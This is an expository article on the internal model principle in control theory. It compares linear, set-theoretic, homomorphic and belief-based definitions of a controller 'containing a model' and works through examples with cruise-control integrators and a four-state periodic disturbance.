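# What "containing a model" means in the different versions of the internal model principle

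## What does the internal model principle claim?

The internal model principle is a family of results in control theory, the field that studies how one system can steer another. Informally, it says that a controller that regulates well must contain a model of whatever produces the signals it has to follow or cancel. Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version, for linear systems, in the mid-1970s. Engineers use the principle mainly to design controllers, while biologists and neuroscientists use it to decide what to look for inside an organism that copes with disturbances. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) surveys both uses. A related idea in cybernetics is Conant and Ashby's slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

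The published versions of the internal model principle give "contains a model" different meanings, and what the principle proves depends on which meaning is used. This ambiguity arises even with a controller so simple that calling part of it a model seems like an exaggeration.

### An integrator on a hill

A car's cruise control holds the speed at 20 metres per second. The car is the plant, the part to be regulated, and the device that sets the throttle is the controller. The error e is the wanted speed minus the actual speed, and regulation means driving e to zero and keeping it there. When the road begins to climb at a steady slope, the slope is a disturbance, an input that the controller cannot change. Control theorists treat it as the output of another system, the exosystem, which runs on its own. For a constant slope w, the exosystem's equation is dw/dt = 0, so w keeps its starting value,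 and hills of different steepness have different starting values. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, recall that Wonham called the exosystem a "convenient fiction", a placeholder for the disturbances that a controller has to compensate for.

Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, describe the car near its set speed by

dv/dt = −0.01(v − 20) − 9.8θ + 1.32(u − 0.1687),

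where v is the speed, θ the slope and u the throttle. A proportional controller adds throttle in proportion to the present error, u = 0.1687 + kp·e, with a fixed gain kp. On a slope of 0.04 the car settles where the right-hand side is zero, at e = 0.392/(0.01 + 1.32kp). With kp = 0.5 it ends up about 0.6 metres per second too slow. With kp = 5 the shortfall falls to about 0.06, but no gain removes it, because this controller supplies extra throttle only when there is an error, and the hill takes extra throttle to climb. High gain also has a price. In another of the textbook's examples, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave steady errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

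An integrator removes this error. It stores the accumulated error z, so that dz/dt = e, and the controller adds ki·z to the throttle, where ki is a second gain. Suppose the car settles at a constant throttle and a constant error. If that error were not zero, z would keep changing, and so would the throttle, so the error must be zero. Åström and Murray point out that this argument assumes a steady state exists but does not assume a linear plant. On the slope of 0.04, the integral term settles at 0.392/1.32, or about 0.30, which is the extra throttle the hill requires. A weaker engine would change that number, but the final error would still be zero. Boyd's *Integral action* shows that, for linear loops, even large changes in the plant's steady-state gain do not affect the final accuracy as long as the loop stays stable.

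Once the error is zero, the integrator obeys dz/dt = 0, which is also the exosystem's equation. Control theorists mean only this match when they call the integrator an internal model. The integrator holds no information about gravity, engines or roads. Åström and Murray remark that a proportional-integral controller does not use predictions of the plant's future state. Yet Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives this same component as the familiar example of an internal model. Both remarks are right, but a reader who assumes that a model must make predictions will misread the principle.

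### Wonham's two assertions

Several later versions use discrete time steps, and the integrator carries over with little change. Let x' be the value of x one step later. Suppose a constant disturbance d equals −1, 0 or 1, and the controller stores a number z. The plant subtracts z from d, so the error is e = d − z. The controller updates by z' = z + e. After one step, z equals d whatever its initial value, and the error stays at zero.

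If the plant scales the controller's output by a factor b, so that e = d − bz, then e' = (1 − b)e. At b = 1.2, an initial error of 1 becomes −0.2, then 0.04, and continues towards zero without any retuning of the controller. A controller that instead measures d directly and sets z = d regulates perfectly at b = 1 without feedback, but at b = 1.2 it leaves a permanent error of −0.2d.

Engineers have long known that error feedback and an internal model together suffice for perfect tracking that survives changes in the plant. Wonham takes up the converse: must a perfect regulator have them? He answers with two assertions, meant to hold for linear and nonlinear regulators alike:

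- Assertion 1: if a controller works by error feedback and regulates perfectly, it contains an internal model.
- Assertion 2: if a controller regulates perfectly and robustly, it must both work by error feedback and contain an internal model.

In error feedback, only the error drives the controller. Regulation is robust, or structurally stable, if it still succeeds exactly after small changes in the system's parameters. Assertion 1 assumes error feedback, whereas Assertion 2 derives it from a stronger requirement on regulation. Perfect regulation alone does not imply feedback, because the controller that measures d regulates perfectly at b = 1 without using the error. That controller is ruled out only when it must also succeed at b = 1.2 without being changed.

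Under both assertions, a controller that succeeds must contain a model. This doesn't imply that adding a model makes a controller good. For example, an integrator with too much gain can destabilise the car.

These brief statements of the assertions also leave out conditions that the proofs need. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, gives the example of a system that outputs zero whatever signal comes in. It regulates perfectly but contains nothing that could generate the signal. Francis and Wonham exclude such cases by requiring the controller to succeed under arbitrary small perturbations of the plant, some of which would let the signal through. Sontag instead requires the output to register sudden changes in the input. For Assertion 1, Wonham adds detectability, which requires different states of the outside world to eventually produce different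 controller states. A controller that the disturbance never reaches does not meet this requirement.

### A signal with four states

A constant signal is too simple to show how the notions of model differ, so the remaining examples use a disturbance that repeats every four steps. Its exosystem stores two numbers, w = (w1, w2), and updates them by w1' = −w2 and w2' = w1, which rotates w by a quarter turn. The disturbance is the first number, d = w1.

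| Step | State (w1, w2) | Disturbance d | Error under the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |

At step 4 the state is (1, 0) again. The last column gives the error when the discrete integrator with b = 1 faces this signal, after any initial mismatch has passed. The integrator's stored number is always the previous value of d, so it is always one step late. The error is therefore never zero, whereas without a controller it would equal d, which is zero half the time. The integrator matches constant signals perfectly but does harm here, which shows why, in practice, the model must fit the exosystem.

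The signal also illustrates the terms that all versions of the principle share. A *state* is a description complete enough to determine what comes next. The pair (w1, w2) is a state, but the value of d alone is not, since either −1 or 1 can follow a 0. The *update map* f sends each state to its successor, here f(w1, w2) = (−w2, w1). A system is *autonomous* if its next state depends only on its present state. The exosystem is autonomous. The integrator is not, because it takes e as input, but the exosystem, plant and controller together form an autonomous system whose states are joint states. While e = 0, the integrator's rule reduces to z' = z, so it runs as if it were autonomous. Wonham formally defines error feedback as the condition that, while regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.

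An *invariant set* is a set of states in which the update map takes every state to a state in the set. The four states in the table form an invariant set, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) alone do not, because the map takes (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The *target set*, which contains the joint states where the regulation goal is met, need not be invariant. If the exosystem starts at (1, 0) with z = 1, the error is zero, but one step later d is 0, z is still 1, and the error is −1.

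An *attractor* here is a set of joint states that every trajectory enters after finitely many steps and never leaves. If the constant disturbance d and z each take values in {−1, 0, 1}, there are nine joint states (d, z). The three with z = d form an attractor, which every trajectory reaches within one step. Requiring finitely many steps is stricter than the usual engineering requirement that the error tend to zero. At b = 1.2, for example, the integrator's error keeps shrinking but never reaches zero unless it starts there. Baltieri and colleagues, who use the term "attracting subsystem", do not require it to be the smallest such set, so the set of all nine joint states also qualifies.

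Two more terms describe how one system can resemble another. A *homomorphism* from a system with update map f to a system with update map g is a map h between their states such that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x. This means that updating a state and then applying h gives the same result as applying h and then updating. If h also reaches every state of the second system, that system is a *homomorphic image* of the first. *Distilling the internal model principle* gives the example of a robot that walks along the integers, one step to the right at a time, where h records only whether its position is even or odd. The image is a two-state system that flips at every step. It preserves the alternation between even and odd but doesn't show that the robot keeps moving right.

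The four-state signal has a two-state image of the same kind. Merging (1, 0) with (−1, 0), and (0, 1) with (0, −1), leaves a system that alternates between "d is not zero" and "d is zero". Merging only (0, 1) and (0, −1) does not work, because the merged state would have to lead to both (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and an update map gives each state only one successor. An *isomorphism* is a homomorphism that reaches every state of the second system and merges no states of the first. A counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0 is isomorphic to the four-state signal because it has the same dynamics with different labels.

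### What each version counts as a model

With these terms the main versions of the principle fit in a sentence each.

- In the linear version, the model is a copy inside the controller of all the exosystem's unstable dynamics, the components of its motion that do not die away, as *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) puts it; with several errors to remove, the controller needs the copy several times over.
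- In the set-theoretic version of Wonham, the model is an isomorphic copy of the exosystem's dynamics, which the controller runs while regulation is perfect.
- In the homomorphic version of Baltieri and colleagues, any homomorphic image of a system is a model of it, so a model may merge states.
- In the discrete-event version, where a controller called a supervisor permits or forbids events such as the start of a machine, the model is a quotient automaton: its states are classes of states of a larger automaton, grouped so that every transition stays well defined.
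- In the trajectory-based version only signals over time matter, and a controller has a model if some part of it can generate every signal that the exosystem can generate, a notion close to the one Sontag uses.
- In the belief-based version, a controller has a model if an observer can assign to each of its states a set of possible outside states, and these sets change from step to step as a consistent reasoner's beliefs would.

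The choice of definition matters because the same mechanism can count as a model under one definition and not under another. For example, a component that only flips between two states in time with the four-state signal is a model of that exosystem under the homomorphic definition, but not under the set-theoretic one, because two states cannot copy four. A controller could not cancel d with this component alone, because the component does not record whether the next nonzero value is 1 or −1. A theorem that every good regulator contains a homomorphic image therefore establishes less about each regulator than a theorem that every good regulator contains an exact copy, although it may cover more regulators.

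Versions of the principle also differ in what the controller models. Wonham proves that it models the exosystem. Baltieri and colleagues first derive a result in which it models the whole regulated system, including the plant and the controller itself. To show that it models the exosystem, they have to add an assumption that they find hard to motivate. Because of differences like these, Sontag calls the principle a "mold" for many possible theorems, whose conclusions depend on the exact meaning of their terms.

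If the definition of "containing a model" is too permissive, the principle's conclusion could be almost empty. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition is this permissive because it covers systems that do not use an internal model. If he is right, a proof that every good regulator meets the definition is no evidence that an agent needs a model of its world to act well.

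## What must a linear controller contain?

For linear systems, "model" is defined strictly enough that arithmetic can show whether a controller contains one. A linear controller updates its stored numbers by multiplying them by a fixed matrix and adding a multiple of its input, and the principle concerns that matrix. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved that a robust regulator with a stable loop must use feedback of the regulated variable, the quantity whose error has to vanish. They also proved that the regulator must contain, inside the feedback loop, a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamic structure of the reference and disturbance signals. They restated the result in Automatica in 1976.

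"Dynamic structure" here means the exosystem modes that do not die out, and "suitably reduplicated" means one copy for each regulated output. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) points out that the controller has to copy the exosystem's dynamics but not the plant's, though knowing the plant helps the designer stabilise the loop.

### Modes that last

A mode of a linear system is a pattern of motion that the update only rescales. If the state points along an eigenvector of the matrix, one step multiplies it by a single number λ, the eigenvalue. A mode whose eigenvalue has size below 1 shrinks to nothing, and one with size above 1 grows. At size exactly 1 it persists. A constant disturbance has eigenvalue 1. The exosystem of the four-state signal has the matrix

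S = [0 −1; 1 0],

written row by row, and its eigenvalues are the complex numbers i and −i. Multiplying by i is a quarter turn, and since i has size 1, the rotation never fades. In continuous time the real part of the eigenvalue plays this role, and modes with a negative real part die out. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, note that linear exosystems have all their eigenvalues on the imaginary axis, where the real part is zero, because regulation is only about what remains in the long run.

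A controller needs no model of a mode that dies out, because in a stable loop the mode's effect on the error dies out too. Suppose the disturbance is a constant plus a part that halves at every step, d = c + 0.5^t. The discrete integrator, z' = z + e with e = d − z, then has the error −0.5^t from step 1 onwards, which goes to zero even though the integrator contains no model of the halving part. The principle therefore requires a model only of the unstable modes, which in this literature include modes that persist as well as modes that grow.

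The minimal polynomial of S summarises what the controller has to copy. It is the lowest-degree polynomial with leading coefficient 1 that gives the zero matrix when S replaces the variable. Two quarter turns reverse every vector, so S² = −I, where I is the identity matrix, and the minimal polynomial is λ² + 1. Every signal d from this exosystem obeys the corresponding rule d'' = −d, where d'' is the value two steps later, whatever the starting state.

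Constant signals obey d' = d, and their minimal polynomial is λ − 1. A signal that rises by the same amount at every step obeys d'' = 2d' − d, and its minimal polynomial is (λ − 1)². The eigenvalue is still 1, but it is now a double root, and one integrator is no longer enough. The discrete integrator stays one step behind such a ramp, so its error settles at the amount the signal rises per step. Removing that error takes two integrators in series.

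### Two controllers for the four-state signal

Suppose the plant's error is e = d − gu, where d is the four-state disturbance, u is the controller's output and g is a gain the designer believes to be 1. Two controllers each store a pair of numbers and output the first, u = x1.

- Controller A takes the error as its input: x1' = −x2 and x2' = x1 + e.
- Controller B measures the disturbance directly: x1' = −x2 and x2' = d.

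At g = 1 the error is d − x1, so A's second equation becomes x2' = x1 + (d − x1) = d, which is B's second equation. The two controllers therefore produce the same joint motion from the same start. In both, x1'' = −x2' = −d. Since d'' is also −d, the output matches the disturbance from step 2 onwards and the error stays at zero.

But their matrices differ. Without the input terms, A updates its state by [0 −1; 1 0], which is S and has eigenvalues i and −i. B updates its state by [0 −1; 0 0], whose eigenvalues are both 0. If someone cut the input wires, A would keep oscillating with period four, and B would come to rest at zero within two steps. By the linear definition, A contains a model of the exosystem and B does not, although an observer of the joint motion at g = 1 could not tell which one was installed.

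The difference shows when the gain changes. In the table, both controllers start from x1 = x2 = 0 at g = 1.2. The table omits the odd steps, where d and both errors are zero.

| Step | Disturbance d | Error under A | Error under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0016 | −0.2 |

Under A the error obeys e'' = (g − 1)e, so at g = 1.2 it falls to a fifth of its value every two steps. Equivalently, the matrix of A's closed loop, [0 −1; 1−g 0], then has eigenvalues of about 0.45 and −0.45. Under B, x1 still equals d after two steps, so the error stays at d − 1.2d = −0.2d.

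Nothing in A represents g. Its matrix sets the frequency, and the accumulated error sets the amplitude, which ends up at 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The same controller works for any g between 0 and 2. Outside that range the loop is unstable or on the edge of instability. The designer therefore needs to know the sign and rough size of the plant's gain, but uses that knowledge to choose the feedback, not the model.

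B also captures the structure of the signal. Its two-step delay and minus sign express the rule d'' = −d, and its x1 correctly forecasts d at every value of g. But B has no path from the error back to its output.

González and Antsaklis (1989), in *Internal Models in Regulation, Stabilization, and Tracking*, prove that the relation between the regulated variable and the plant's output always contains an internal model, even when robustness is not required. They reject the view that a regulator like B has none. Let y = gu be what the plant subtracts from d. Then A gives y'' = −y − ge. Since d = e + y, B gives y'' = −gy − ge. At g = 1 the two relations are the same, and setting e = 0 gives the exosystem's own rule. At g = 1.2, setting e = 0 in B's relation gives y'' = −1.2y, which generates steady oscillations at a higher frequency than the exosystem's.

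So B has a model in González and Antsaklis's sense, but only while the gain is exactly right. They also allow that the relation need not correspond to any component of the system, and in B it doesn't. It results from combining the controller's equations with the plant's. This sense of "contain" is weaker than Francis and Wonham's, and it suits a theorem about regulation without robustness better than a search for a mechanism.

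If robustness doesn't matter, the plant can also supply the model. Suppose a plant accumulates its input, y' = y + u, the target r is constant, and the controller has no memory, u = 0.5(r − y). The error halves at every step and goes to zero because the plant is an integrator. (Wonham's first assertion excludes this case through its detectability condition, since a controller without memory cannot register which target is set.) If the plant begins to leak, so that y' = 0.9y + u, the error settles at a sixth of r. A suitably tuned controller with its own integrator would still remove this error. The model has to be in the controller only when robustness is required, because changes in the plant cannot damage it there.

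Engineers build systems that keep the signal model outside the stabilising loop, as B does. *Adaptive and Switching Internal Model Design* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such designs, called adaptive feedforward control, for stable plants whose equations are not known in advance. A simple version would have controller B output k·x1 instead of x1 and adjust k by k' = k + 0.5·e·x1. At g = 1.2, k approaches 1/1.2 and the error disappears. This does not contradict the theorem, because the product e·x1 makes the controller nonlinear and the error now affects the output through k.

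### Why the model is necessary

A controller needs feedback to cancel a nonzero disturbance at both gains. If u depends on the disturbance alone, the same u must satisfy d − u = 0 at g = 1 and d − 1.2u = 0 at g = 1.2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives u = 0, so d must also be 0.

To see why an error-driven controller needs the model, write it as x' = Cx + He with output u = Kx, where C, H and K are fixed matrices, and suppose that the loop is stable. Once the effects of the starting state have faded, everything in the loop moves in time with the exosystem, so the controller's state is a fixed linear function of the exosystem's state, x = Γw. Perfect regulation means that e = 0, which leaves x' = Cx. But x' is also Γw' = ΓSw. The two expressions agree for every w, and therefore

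ΓS = CΓ.

This equation makes Γ a homomorphism from the exosystem to the controller as it runs with zero error.

Let v be an eigenvector of the exosystem, with Sv = λv. The equation gives C(Γv) = λ(Γv), so either Γv is zero or λ is an eigenvalue of the controller's matrix. If Γv were zero, the controller would output nothing in response to this mode, and any effect of the mode on the error would remain. The controller must therefore have every lasting eigenvalue whose mode would otherwise show up in the error. In the example, a zero error requires x1 = d/g. An error-driven controller has to produce this oscillation while its input is zero, and it can do so only if i and −i are among its eigenvalues. *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) defines a regulator as having the "explicit internal model property" if it can generate all the required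 signals while the error is identically zero.

*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* reaches the same conclusion with a different proof that uses only reference signals. A controller that has to follow a signal therefore needs the model even if nothing disturbs the plant. According to the paper, its condition may be too strong when there are disturbances but no reference signals.

Conversely, a model together with a stable loop is enough, because of resonance. If a lasting part of the error oscillated with period four, it would push controller A in time with A's own oscillation, as someone pushes a swing, and A's state would grow without limit. No state can do so in a stable loop with a bounded disturbance, so the error can have no such part. The argument for the integrator on the hill is the special case λ = 1. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation*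 (2026) cautions that the guarantee concerns only where the error ends up and implies little about how the error and the control input behave on the way there.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in the exosystem. Controller A tolerates a wide range of gains, but its period has to be exactly right. If the disturbance is a sine wave with a period of 4.1 steps instead of 4, the remaining error at g = 1 has about 8 per cent of the disturbance's amplitude. With a period of 5 steps, it has about 62 per cent. The integrator doesn't have this problem, because all constant signals come from the same exosystem and differ only in their starting values. This contrast is central to Sepulchre and colleagues' criticism of the theory. They call integral control the theory's clearest success because it "requires no calibration at all", whereas they consider it unrealistic in practice to require an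 exact replica of a more complicated signal generator.

The usual remedy is to let the controller adapt its model while it runs. Sepulchre and colleagues argue that adaptation has historically reduced robustness. They propose relaxing the goal instead, so that a regulator has to reproduce only discrete events, such as the moments when a pendulum passes through its lowest point. They give examples but say that no theory of this exists yet.

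### One copy for each output

The word "reduplicated" matters when there is more than one error to remove. Suppose the same four-state disturbance d affects two outputs, with errors e1 = d − g1·u1 and e2 = d − g2·u2. When both gains are 1, a single controller A can remove both errors by taking e1 as its input and sending x1 to both outputs. If g2 changes to 1.2, the first error still goes to zero but the second settles at −0.2d, because this controller is no better than B for the second output. If A instead takes the average of the two errors as its input, the average goes to zero, but the individual errors settle at about 0.09d and −0.09d.

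A single oscillator fails because it has only one amplitude and one phase to adjust. The ratio and phase shift between its outputs are therefore fixed, but the required outputs were equal at the old gains and are d and d/1.2 at the new ones. Two separate copies of A, each receiving its own error, solve the problem for any g1 and g2 between 0 and 2.

A Jordan block is a group of linked modes with the same eigenvalue. An ordinary mode is a block of size 1, and the linked pair that generates a ramp is a block of size 2. In *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014) state the classical rule for p outputs in these terms. For each Jordan block of the exosystem, the controller's matrix must have at least p blocks with the same eigenvalue and the same or greater size.

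The proof extends the argument for one output. A small change in the plant or in the way signals enter it can change the proportions in which a mode appears in the p errors. The controller must be able to cancel every such combination while its input is zero. These combinations form a p-dimensional space, so the controller needs at least p independent states that evolve at the mode's eigenvalue without input. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen trace the finite-dimensional version of this rule to Davison and to Francis and Wonham in *The Structure of Robust Controllers for Distributed Parameter Systems*.

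Whether p copies are necessary depends on which changes the controller must tolerate. If g1 and g2 always change together, the single oscillator that feeds both outputs is enough. In *Reduced Order Internal Models in Robust Output Regulation*, Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2013) found that a change in the plant matters only through its effect on the plant's response at the exosystem's frequencies. In one of their examples, the plant is a damped wave and the controller stores a single number. Uncertainty about the damping does not affect the tracking of constant signals, because it leaves the response to constants unchanged. *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain* (2016) mentions a more extreme case, with more than two outputs and only two possible plants, in which the controller does not need the full set of copies.

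But even a limited range of changes to the plant is enough to bring the full requirement back. Paunonen and Pohjolainen prove that all p copies are necessary if the controller must tolerate every arbitrarily small rank-one change to any one of the plant's four matrices. A rank-one change is the simplest kind of change to a matrix, such as altering g2 but not g1. The older proofs relied on uncertainty about how the exosystem produces the reference signal, but engineers usually know that signal accurately. Paunonen and Pohjolainen's result shows that the full model is necessary even when the reference is known.

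The copies need not be visible as separate parts. If controller A stored x1 and the sum s = x1 + x2, its update with zero error would be x1' = x1 − s and s' = 2x1 − s. The matrix of these equations still has the eigenvalues i and −i, although it no longer looks like a quarter turn. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen show that a suitable choice of coordinates splits a robust controller into two blocks. A servocompensator holds the p copies and receives only the error, and a stabilising controller takes the servocompensator's state and the error and keeps the loop stable. In these coordinates, the controller literally contains a model, because one block is the model and the engineer can design it separately.

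*Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* observes that copying every mode for every output makes controllers large. A signal made of a constant and the four-state oscillation has the minimal polynomial (λ − 1)(λ² + 1), of degree 3, so with three outputs the internal model alone stores nine numbers.

A periodic signal with jumps or corners contains infinitely many frequencies, and engineers who control disk drives and robot arms need to track such signals accurately. Paunonen and Pohjolainen's 2014 paper extends the copy rule to these exosystems and to plants such as a heated rod, whose temperature varies continuously along its length. In this setting the closed loop usually cannot settle at an exponential rate, so the theory requires only that the loop's own motion eventually die away.

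*Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015) keeps the exponential rate by restricting the exosystem to finitely many modes, and again shows that the p copies are necessary and sufficient when there are finitely many outputs. With infinitely many outputs, counting copies no longer makes sense, so mathematicians use the resonance argument as the definition of a model instead. Under this definition, the controller must meet two requirements, called the G-conditions. First, every nonzero error must affect the controller's state. Second, the controller must not be able to oscillate steadily at an exosystem frequency while the error at that frequency is nonzero.

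A controller can also need less than a full copy of the exosystem. Suppose two identical oscillators with states v and w, each making a quarter turn at every step, together produce the disturbance d = v1 + w1, and there is one output. This exosystem stores four numbers, but d still obeys d'' = −d and the minimal polynomial is still λ² + 1, so controller A, which stores only two numbers, cancels the disturbance without modification. The exosystem has two Jordan blocks of size 1 for each eigenvalue, but the controller needs only one such block per eigenvalue. The same rule appears in González and Antsaklis's formula for the robust case, which requires the controller to contain the largest invariant factor of the exosystem, here the minimal polynomial, once for each output.

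Controller A cannot distinguish v = (1, 0) with w = (0, 0) from the reverse, because both produce the same disturbance forever. It models the sum of the two oscillators rather than each one separately. Wonham's set-theoretic theorem guarantees an isomorphic copy of the exosystem, so its detectability condition has to exclude this pair of identical oscillators. With two outputs and one oscillator, the controller stores twice as many numbers as the exosystem, but for any fixed pair of gains its two copies eventually move in step. The states it then passes through correspond one to one to the states of a single oscillator, and the second copy is useful only when the gains change.

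## When does a controller hold an exact copy of the outside dynamics?

The equation ΓS = CΓ, which forces a linear controller to contain the exosystem's lasting eigenvalues, makes sense without matrices because it needs only two update rules and a map that carries one to the other. In *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, Wonham (1976) proved a version of the principle for abstract automata, which are sets of states with an update rule and no other structure. He restated it in 2018 using only sets and functions.

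### The loop after it has settled

A joint state consists of an exosystem state, a plant state and a controller state. X is the set of joint states, and α is the joint update map. The map γ takes each joint state to its controller state, which belongs to the set XC. K is the target set. The exosystem has states w and its own update map αE.

Wonham takes X to be finite and assumes that a map i assigns a different joint state i(w) to each exosystem state w and respects the dynamics, so that α(i(w)) = i(αE(w)). Wonham also assumes that the set X* of these joint states is an attractor. Once the loop has settled, the exosystem's state therefore determines the states of the plant and the controller. Perfect regulation means that X* lies inside K.

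Controllers A and B from the linear theory fit this description when they face the four-state signal. At a gain of 1, both produce the joint update

(w1, w2, x1, x2) → (−w2, w1, −x2, w1).

If x1 and x2 start at −1, 0 or 1, they only ever take those values, so X has 4 × 9 = 36 states. K consists of the twelve states with x1 = w1, where the error is zero. After one step x2 equals w2, and after two steps x1 equals w1 as well. X* therefore consists of the four joint states in which the controller's pair equals the exosystem's, and i(w) = (w, w). In the other eight states of K, x2 differs from w2, so the error is zero only by coincidence and the loop leaves K at the next step.

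### The feedback condition and detectability

The feedback condition, Wonham's formal version of error feedback, requires that, while the loop is in K, the controller's present state determines its next state. As a formula, for any two joint states x and y in K,

if γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).

Wonham writes this with equivalence kernels. The kernel of a function is the grouping that puts two inputs together when the function gives them the same output. One grouping refines another if each of its groups lies wholly within a group of the other. In this notation the condition is

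ker(γ|K) ≤ ker(γ∘α|K),

where |K restricts a function to K, γ∘α means "update, then read off the controller's state", and ≤ means "refines". The left side groups the target states by the controller's present state, and the right side groups them by its next state. If the left grouping refines the right one, anyone who knows the controller's present state can compute its next state without knowing anything else about the loop.

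In the example, grouping the twelve target states by the controller's present state gives nine groups. Six contain a single state, because x1 = 1 or x1 = −1 leaves only one possible w. The other three contain two states each, because x1 = 0 is compatible with both w = (0, 1) and w = (0, −1). Only these pairs could violate the condition, but they satisfy it because the controller's next state is (−x2, w1) and w1 is 0 in both members of each pair.

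Detectability concerns only the attractor. If two joint states in X* differ, the controller's states must also differ at some point as the loop runs on from them. Writing αⁿ for n updates in a row, the condition on any x and y in X* is

if γ(αⁿ(x)) = γ(αⁿ(y)) for n = 0, 1, 2, …, then x = y.

An observer who watched only the controller for long enough could then work out where in X* the loop started. With A and B, the observer could do this immediately, because the controller's state equals w in X*.

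### Three conclusions and their proof

From stability, perfect regulation, the feedback condition and detectability, Wonham draws three conclusions.

- Autonomy: exactly one map αC from XC to itself satisfies αC(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K.
- Commutation: on the attractor this map keeps pace with the exosystem, so αC(γ(i(w))) = γ(i(αE(w))) for every w.
- Injectivity: γ sends different states of X* to different controller states.

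Commutation makes the map from w to γ(i(w)) a homomorphism. Injectivity ensures that the map sends distinct exosystem states to distinct controller states, so the controller states that occur in X* form an isomorphic copy of the exosystem. Wonham's 2018 note omits the short proof.

Autonomy follows from the feedback condition. For each controller state c, let αC(c) be γ(α(x)), where x is any joint state in K with γ(x) = c. The feedback condition guarantees the same result for every such x, so αC is well defined, and it is the only map satisfying αC(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for all x in K. This assumes that every controller state occurs in K. Otherwise αC is determined only at the states that do.

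Commutation also requires regulation. Because X* lies inside K, the equation for αC holds at i(w), so αC(γ(i(w))) = γ(α(i(w))) = γ(i(αE(w))). Trajectories never leave X*, so repeating this step gives γ(αⁿ(x)) = αCⁿ(γ(x)) for every x in X* and every n.

The proof of injectivity uses detectability. Suppose x and y in X* have the same controller state. By the last formula, their controller states also agree at every later step, so x = y by detectability.

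The proof does not use the part of the stability assumption that says trajectories starting outside X* reach it. That part only ensures that the copy eventually runs, whatever the starting state.

For A and B, αC is the quarter turn (x1, x2) → (−x2, x1). It acts on all nine controller states, fixing (0, 0) and moving the four corner states, such as (1, 1), in a separate cycle. Only the four states that occur in X* form the copy of the exosystem. Injectivity also implies that a controller meeting the assumptions has at least as many states as the exosystem.

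Each assumption is needed separately, although the proof is so short that they may seem to contain the conclusion already. In each of the following cases, one assumption fails while the others hold. The gain is 1 throughout, and the exosystem is built from the four-state signal.

| Controller | What fails | Autonomy | Commutation | Injectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures w2, stores z' = −w2 and outputs z | Feedback condition | No | No | No |
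| Discrete integrator, z' = z + e | Perfect regulation | Yes | No | No |
| Controller A with two identical oscillators | Detectability | Yes | Yes | No |

The controller that measures w2 cancels the disturbance from step 1 onwards, because the next value of w1 is always −w2. It stores only −1, 0 or 1, so it has too few states to copy the four states of the outside system. From z = 0 it moves to −1 or 1, depending on w2, so its present state does not determine its next one. This controller regulates perfectly without a model in Wonham's sense, which shows that the theorem depends on the feedback condition.

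The integrator holds its value at zero error, so its αC is the identity map. With the four-state signal, however, it settles into a cycle outside K. Its stored value repeats the sequence 0, 1, 0, −1, which αC does not describe.

Two identical oscillators with states v and w have sixteen joint states, but controller A follows only their sum. Wonham notes that one could drop detectability by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", the system that results from merging all states that the controller never distinguishes. In this example the observable factor has nine states, one for each possible value of v + w, and A holds an exact copy of it. But merging can reduce the exosystem to a single state, as it does when the disturbance never reaches the controller and the controller stays at rest.

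### Two wirings with the same joint map

Controller A computes x2' = x1 + e from the error, and controller B computes x2' = d from the disturbance. At a gain of 1 they have the same joint map, target set and attractor, and the theorem involves only these three objects. Both controllers therefore contain an exact copy of the exosystem by Wonham's definition, although B contains no model by the linear definition.

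B satisfies the feedback condition even though it doesn't receive the error. Inside K, the disturbance that B measures equals x1, which B already stores, so the measurement adds no information. The condition's usual name, error feedback, can mislead because the condition concerns what determines the controller's next state, not which signals it receives.

According to Baltieri and colleagues, a controller that satisfies the condition works in a closed loop outside the target set and in an open loop inside it. They connect this with the idea in cognitive science that a representation is "decouplable" or "detachable", meaning it can run without input from what it represents. A fits that description. B meets Wonham's formula but isn't detachable, because it depends on its input at every step. Baltieri and colleagues also observe that a model in their sense, which generalises Wonham's, is a map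 in an outside designer's description of the systems and need not correspond to a mechanism inside the controller.

Their own formulation of autonomy is stricter than Wonham's in one respect. For any given controller state, the controller's next state must be the same whichever of the attractor's plant states it is paired with, even if the two never occur together in the attractor. This makes no difference to a controller that reads only the error, since the error is zero throughout the attractor. But if B read the disturbance from a gauge in the plant, it would pass Wonham's test and fail this one, because a different gauge reading would change its next state.

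### From robustness to feedback

For his second assertion, Wonham has to derive the feedback condition from robustness. Comparing two gains shows why this might work. When the controller state is (1, 0) and the error is zero, d is 1 at a gain of 1 and 1.2 at a gain of 1.2, where the disturbance is a stronger signal of the same period. In both cases the controller has to output 1, 0, −1, 0 and so on, and A moves to (0, 1) because it adds an error of zero to x1. B copies the disturbance, so it moves to (0, 1) at a gain of 1 but to (0, 1.2) at a gain of 1.2, where its error does not stay at zero. A controller that succeeds at both gains has to update its state the same way for both signals as long as the error is zero.

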